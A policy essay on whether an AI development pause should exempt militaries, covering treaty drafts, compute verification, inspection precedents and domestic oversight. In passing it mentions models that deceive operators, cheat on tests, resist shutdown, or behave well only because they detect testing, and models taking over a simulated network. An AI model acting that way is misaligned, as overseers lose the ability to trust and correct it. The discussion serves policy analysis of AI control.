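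A government could pay for far more safety research than charities do. METR, a nonprofit, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. 1% of the $46.0 billion that the Pentagon wants for AI infrastructure would be $460 million, more than six times as much. A military site could also protect dangerous research better. METR had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

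Armed forces also have a long record of serious safety work. During the Second World War the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied why American bomber pilots kept raising their wheels after landing when they meant to raise their flaps. The two controls looked alike and sat side by side. Chapanis put a small wheel on the landing-gear control and a wedge on the flap control, and American civil aviation rules still require knobs of those shapes.

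Secret research can be years ahead of public research. In the 1970s the US government adopted an encryption standard that IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. Many academics suspected that its unexplained tables hid a back door. Around 1990, researchers outside government published a powerful new way to attack codes, and the tables turned out to resist it very well. IBM's designers had known about the attack since 1974 but kept it secret after talks with the NSA. For about fifteen years, outsiders could not use this work or tell whether the tables had been strengthened or sabotaged.

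Good safety research also doesn't help if commanders ignore it. In 1974 Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that some older weapons might not be safe in a fire or a crash. The Air Force kept one of the suspect missiles on bombers ready for take-off until 1990, when the concerns became public and the defence secretary ordered it removed. Sandia's engineers had the access, money and expertise that an exempt AI programme could offer its alignment researchers, but it still took sixteen years and publicity to get the missile removed.

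### The comparison with Los Alamos

The commenter who defended a moratorium against the fear of secret projects also thinks safety research could survive in secret. Academic communities with security clearances already study subjects that are not inherently military, such as game theory, genetics and corporate governance. The commenter expects joining classified alignment research to be about as hard as qualifying to work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Much of the field would stay open, because secrecy would mainly cover model architecture, algorithms and hardware.

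Los Alamos shows that scientists can do brilliant work in secret. It was also more open to foreigners than a modern clearance system. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen until 1944, well after he joined the atomic bomb project. But Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, so a government can also cite Los Alamos as a reason to restrict foreigners' access.

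The comparison is weaker on how researchers learn that they are wrong. When the physicists exploded a test bomb in the desert in July 1945, they could see that it worked without an outside critic. Alignment has no such test, since a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Secrecy about architecture would also hamper interpretability, because researchers need to know how a model is built to study what happens inside it.

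The commenter was also defending a moratorium meant to apply to everyone, under which classified researchers would have time and no product to deliver. In an exempt programme, they would work alongside colleagues racing a rival state, for a sponsor who wanted the next model soon.

### Lower safety thresholds

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that armed forces are adopting general-purpose models under weaker safety standards than they apply to other dangerous technology, with talk of an AI arms race as the excuse.

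Their argument depends on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis while promoting civilian nuclear power. He suggested that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Engineers could then test designs against that limit. Starr thought experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept.

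No legislature has set such a threshold for general-purpose AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that companies and AI safety organisations have used their own judgement instead. They object that these groups have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from older engineering fields but given them looser meanings. A model can then appear to meet a defence standard without the evidence that engineers would demand for a missile or a reactor. The damage may spread to civilian uses, because military safety standards often influence civilian ones.

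Khlaaf and Myers West's warning applies well to an exemption, since a government would justify both the exemption and the lower standards by the fear of falling behind. Their preferred remedy is harder to apply, because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a model will deceive its operators in the way engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks. They also regard existential risk from AI as speculative and blame much of the problem on the AI safety field. They would want an exempt programme to hire more safety engineers, and might not much mind if it hired fewer alignment researchers.

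### Reliability for an army and safety for everyone

An exempt programme would study how to make its models do what commanders want. Much of this research would also help civilians if it were shared with them, because military and civilian users both need models that do not deceive their operators, cheat on tests or resist being switched off.

They need different things when the model can harm people who are not its users. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through Ukrainian accounting software. It crippled banks and ministries in Ukraine, then reached companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion, but the hackers may still have considered the attack a success.

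An army could rely on an AI model that carried out such an attack on command, and its researchers could truthfully report that the model was aligned with its operators. The researchers would have tested whether the model disabled the target. People in other countries would want to know whether it could be trusted not to go beyond that target, but they would have no say in whether anyone tested this.

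## How a pause could cover or limit military AI

A pause could protect outsiders better by covering the armed forces or by letting independent inspectors check what they do. Drafters can choose from four main designs.

| Design | What armed forces may do | Who checks | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Whatever civilians may do | The regulator or treaty body that checks companies | Chip records, power use, inspections, informants |
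| Use without training | Run existing models but train nothing stronger | Inspectors at data centres | Signs of training, such as heavy traffic between chips |
| Capped and inspected exemption | Train with a fixed amount of compute at declared sites | Inspectors whom both sides accept | Chip counts, meters, surprise visits |
| Broad exemption with stronger domestic oversight | Train anything the government approves | Cleared evaluators, civilian agencies, legislators | Audits and whistleblowers |

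Without an exemption, any large military training run breaks the rules, so inspectors don't have to judge what the model is for. Enforcement is difficult because a civilian regulator can fine a company but can't force its way onto a military base if the president backs the base commander. A treaty partner can apply more pressure by threatening to stop complying too, but only if it finds out about the violation.

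Letting armed forces keep using existing models would preserve most of what they now get from AI, including planning and intelligence analysis. This would be an exemption only if civilians faced stricter limits, for instance if the pause also made companies switch off their strongest models. It would not protect against existing models that are already dangerous. The models that took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network were finished products, and an army could keep using them for hacking. Drafters would also have to decide how much retraining makes an existing model a new one.

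A capped exemption would let a defence ministry keep a small programme in reserve. But a fixed cap would permit more capable models over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, then after two years a cap of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. The programme would also keep an experienced team together, ready to exceed the cap if the agreement collapsed.

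A broad exemption with better domestic oversight would disrupt the armed forces least. It could reduce the risk of a coup or of careless research, but it would do little to prevent an arms race, because governments have no reason to trust another country's auditors.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI, the institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with no military exemption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban every training run above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model and a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, while smaller ones would not. People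 could keep using existing models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

Each state would promise not to conduct a banned run or let anyone in its territory do so, which covers both armed forces and contractors. The small models that guide most drones would normally fall below the limits, but larger military models would not. If the Pentagon wanted to use 10²³ operations to train a model on surveillance footage, it would have to give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to the code and data, including any classified data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing.

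The technical staff could permit larger runs for purposes they considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. The draft does not list defence among these purposes, and either the United States or China could veto a permission.

So that the limits could be enforced, states would have 120 days to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need 12 days. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power meters, and could rerun some computations to check that the owner had described them truthfully.

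Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring of their data centres, some of which do no AI work. The draft therefore makes one concession, allowing sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The coalition would still have to establish that nobody was doing dangerous AI work there.

This concession depends on technology that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that present remote monitoring probably has weaknesses that a chip's owner could exploit, so reliable checks would need people on site. If the coalition could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Until the technology improved, a military might therefore have to choose between letting foreign inspectors into its data centre and leaving the chips idle.

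Another weakness is that the draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to help much in building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. An army free to run such models on thousands of chips could use them to develop better algorithms without starting a banned training run. The draft forbids that research, but it would be much harder to detect than a training run.

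A state could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could respond to a serious violation with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### ControlAI's narrower ban

The campaign group ControlAI would ban superintelligence everywhere but let armed forces keep most other AI. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", such as computing power and the models now in use. They favour banning superintelligence even if only one country does so, because nobody could control it. But they oppose any country giving up precursors by itself, since armies already rely on them and an American ban on new data centres would amount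 to unilateral disarmament. They would regulate and monitor precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

This answers the objection that a rival might not stop. The Pentagon would keep its chips and models until China accepted the same rules, and would then give up only what the rules covered. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would stop the Pentagon from training any model close to the current frontier.

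This flexibility leaves the boundary vague. Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity, but give no amount of compute or test score at which a project must stop. A military laboratory could come very close to the boundary while insisting that it was only improving a precursor. Better algorithms make this easier, because a laboratory could make a lot of progress in the data centres it already has. Leahy and Alfour point out that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73.

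Armed forces would also face some limits on how they used the AI they kept. The proposal includes possible sanctions on countries that "integrate general purpose AI into command-and-control loops of their military". The United States might already meet this condition, since Central Command used Claude during Epic Fury.

### What inspectors would have to find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: locating the computers, checking that known computers are not doing a large training run, and confirming that safety evaluation results are genuine. Military secrecy makes all three harder, to different degrees.

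Large data centres are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Even a secret government programme usually buys its chips from a company that keeps sales records. But smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the first count of chips would be uncertain. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

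Once inspectors have located a site, they have some ways to tell training from ordinary use without reading secret data. Training a large model in 2025 required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so an operator could fit slow cables to limit training and let inspectors check them. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones. This stage is harder to distinguish because generating answers looks a lot like ordinary use.

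Research on algorithms is the hardest to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, warns that AI could keep improving through better data and algorithms if only compute were controlled. The draft therefore provides for interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. At an American weapons laboratory, this could mean Chinese officials questioning scientists with Top Secret clearances while an American official listened. By giving enough detail to convince the Chinese officials, a scientist might also reveal how to build a better model.

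### Fuel for nuclear submarines

Nuclear inspection rules make an exception for material that a state wants to keep secret for military reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, but not nuclear-powered submarines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally keeps account of all the nuclear material in these countries, but paragraph 14 of its standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine fuel.

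A state that withdraws nuclear material from IAEA inspections for a military activity must promise not to use it in a weapon. It must tell the agency the quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and must accept inspections again when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency cannot demand classified information about the military activity or the right to approve it.

The provision lets a state keep the reactor's design and the submarine's movements secret. But the state could also secretly turn the fuel into a bomb, since inspectors may not see the fuel for years and some naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. No state is known to have used the provision, so its safeguards are untested. Australia and Brazil plan to acquire nuclear submarines and have discussed special arrangements with the IAEA. Australia is due to receive its reactors as sealed units, which would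 make the fuel difficult to remove.

A similar rule for AI would let a government withdraw a declared number of chips from monitoring and return them later. This would protect military secrets well but give other states much less assurance than the nuclear rule. If uranium is missing when the fuel comes back, inspectors have a chance of noticing. Chips come back intact whether they have translated documents or trained a frontier model, and the model fits on a few disks. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. The rule would therefore have to limit how much computation the withdrawn chips did, as well as their number. That would require a sealed meter, which the owner would have to trust not to leak secrets and other states would have to trust to count correctly.

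### Managed access to secret sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes the opposite approach and lets inspectors into secret sites under restrictions. Any member can request a surprise "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state must let the team in, but it may remove secret papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can also limit the inspectors to a few buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

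Managed-access rules protect unrelated secrets, such as the shape of a nearby aircraft. They suit chemical inspections because chemicals leave physical traces, so inspectors can test a sample for a banned agent without reading any documents. A banned training run leaves its clearest evidence in the software and logs, which an army would most want to hide. Managed access could work for AI if inspectors relied on cabling, power records and a sample of rerun computations, but they would be less certain of their findings.

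The larger weakness is political. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Britain did not request one in Russia even after an attacker used a nerve agent from the Soviet-developed Novichok family in Salisbury in 2018. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right.

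MIRI's draft adopts the chemical convention's challenge inspections and shortens the wait for access to 24 hours, but makes inspections easier to block. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it, and the accused state has no vote. Under MIRI's draft, the council must approve an inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own bases, and the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants, or threaten to act alone.

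### Would states accept limits?

States have accepted strict limits on their armed forces before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START nuclear treaty, under which American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's sites. But inspectors could count ships and missiles, and neither treaty stopped research on better ones. Some arms treaties have broken down. The United States left a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

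People who argue for exempting defence usually treat the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows why a risk of extinction might change this. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both hold back.

If the rival is racing, you have good reason to race too, because finishing first lowers the extinction risk by ten percentage points and gives your country more influence if humanity survives. If the rival is holding back, racing would still gain you influence, but it would raise the extinction risk from 10% to 50%, so most governments ought to hold back too. Each side then does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay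 at their posts.

How much trust a government needs depends on what it values. Suppose it gives a score of 1 to a surviving world that it leads, 0.5 to one that its rival leads, 0.75 to one that neither dominates, and 0 to extinction. Suppose also that it would win any race it entered. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives the following values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
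|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You race | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

If p is the probability that the rival is really holding back, restraint is worth

0.675p + 0.2(1 − p),

and racing is worth 0.5. Restraint is better only when p is above about 63%. A more hostile government, which scored a rival-led world at 0.2 and a shared one at 0.6, would have to be about 91% sure. A government with the original scores that expected only an even chance of beating a racing rival would need about 46%, because racing would protect it less.

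Carlsmith's example contains only the extinction risks, and the scores here are invented. But the calculation shows how doubts about verification can undo an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep. If American inspectors can't see into Chinese bases, p falls, and below some point racing becomes rational even for a government that fears extinction. An open exemption does similar damage even if nobody cheats, because the rival knows the programme exists but can only guess how advanced it is.

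The argument also assumes that both governments believe the risk is real. Carlsmith notes that a leader who doesn't will race regardless of what the other side does. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, so the United States may currently have such a leader, though its steps towards a hotline with Beijing suggest some concern about accidents.

A government could try to keep its exemption and promise not to abuse it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a related promise, that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see two obstacles. The promise has to hold after AI has made the United States much stronger, when breaking it would bring far larger gains. It also has to hold when the country's leaders or their goals change. They think reassurance is more feasible if the adversary is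 unsure how capable or hostile the United States is, because a modest increase in confidence might then be enough to prevent a war. A promise to keep an exempt programme defensive would face the same two obstacles.

An agreement also becomes harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. It holds for 25.5 months if both countries carry out matching safety research that the other can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring as well extends this to 31.8 months.

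These figures illustrate a model and do not forecast how long a real agreement would last, but they suggest that cheap verification is worth developing before negotiations begin. A military exemption would probably shorten an agreement, because the exempt chips could speed up a breakout.

Waiting also carries risks. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models could eventually leave governments unable to restrain AI. He recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return when it comes. If he is right, a government that exempts its armed forces now and plans to include them later may find that inspectors can no longer verify their compliance.

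### Oversight at home

A country that keeps a broad exemption can still make the exempt work safer. It could start by appointing independent evaluators with security clearances. JASON, a group of outside scientists, has advised the US government on classified questions since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons and concluded that most types would last at least a century, which weakened the case for replacing them soon. The government published a summary. But in 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with the group, and the agency that maintains nuclear weapons had to take over as sponsor. Evaluators of an exempt AI programme would need funding that the programme's sponsor could not cancel, and the right to publish unclassified conclusions.

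Whistleblowers could reveal what a sponsor hides even from its evaluators. But they have weaker protection against retaliation in intelligence work than in most jobs. An intelligence officer who loses a post can ask inspectors general to review the case, but usually can't sue. A pause law could give intelligence whistleblowers access to a court with cleared judges and lawyers, and let them report safety concerns directly to a civilian agency.

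MIRI's draft goes much further: it would cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation to the coalition, forbid prosecuting that person and offer them asylum abroad. This might be the best way to expose a hidden military project, because many of its staff would share the fear of superintelligence. But it would also protect an American engineer who gave classified information to a body that included China, and Congress is unlikely to accept that.

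The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a useful US precedent for giving a civilian agency access to military programmes. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Its staff have security clearances, work at some of the sites and publish regular unclassified reports. The board cannot order a site to close, but the energy secretary must respond publicly to its recommendations. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's right to information.

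Such an agency would also address Leicht's concern that civilian bodies lose their expertise once they lose access. One remedy is to give civilian staff access from the first day of an exempt programme and pay them well enough to stay. The Commerce Department's weakened testing centre would be the obvious candidate for this role, but Congress would have to rebuild it or create another agency.

Expiry dates help only if legislators know enough to refuse a renewal. The law behind the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records had an expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times while the public knew nothing about the collection. After Snowden's disclosures, the next expiry date forced Congress to reconsider the law. The authority lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress voted to end the bulk collection the next day. A military exemption should therefore expire before the pause does, and Congress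 should receive the evaluators' findings well before it votes on renewal. If Congress did not renew the exemption, the armed forces would have to stop the exempted work, whereas a waiver that a president can renew alone could last indefinitely.

### The 2027 defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, was this year's best opportunity to put limits on military AI into American law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon over the preceding year, which might have made lawmakers more willing to impose conditions.

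In June, as military use of AI and autonomous weapons was becoming more common, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defense bill meant to ensure that humans keep authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on both AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include "robust guardrails" in the final bill so that the defense department would respect safety, ethics and its legal obligations when developing military AI.

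The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, authorising a record $1.15 trillion (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with the Senate committee's version. The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both houses then still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

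The final text of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections that bear on oversight. They cover JASON's advisory role and the availability of annual reports from the Pentagon's independent testing office, which removed the links to 25 years of those reports in July. The bill also sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and creates a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. No section heading in its part on research and testing mentions human authority over lethal force, but Kelly's provision could be elsewhere in the bill.

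The provision would write human authority over decisions to use force into statute, so a defence secretary could not remove the requirement simply by rewriting Directive 3000.09. But it would not limit the training of models. During a pause that exempted defence, a contractor could comply fully and still train a model of any size for hacking or military planning.
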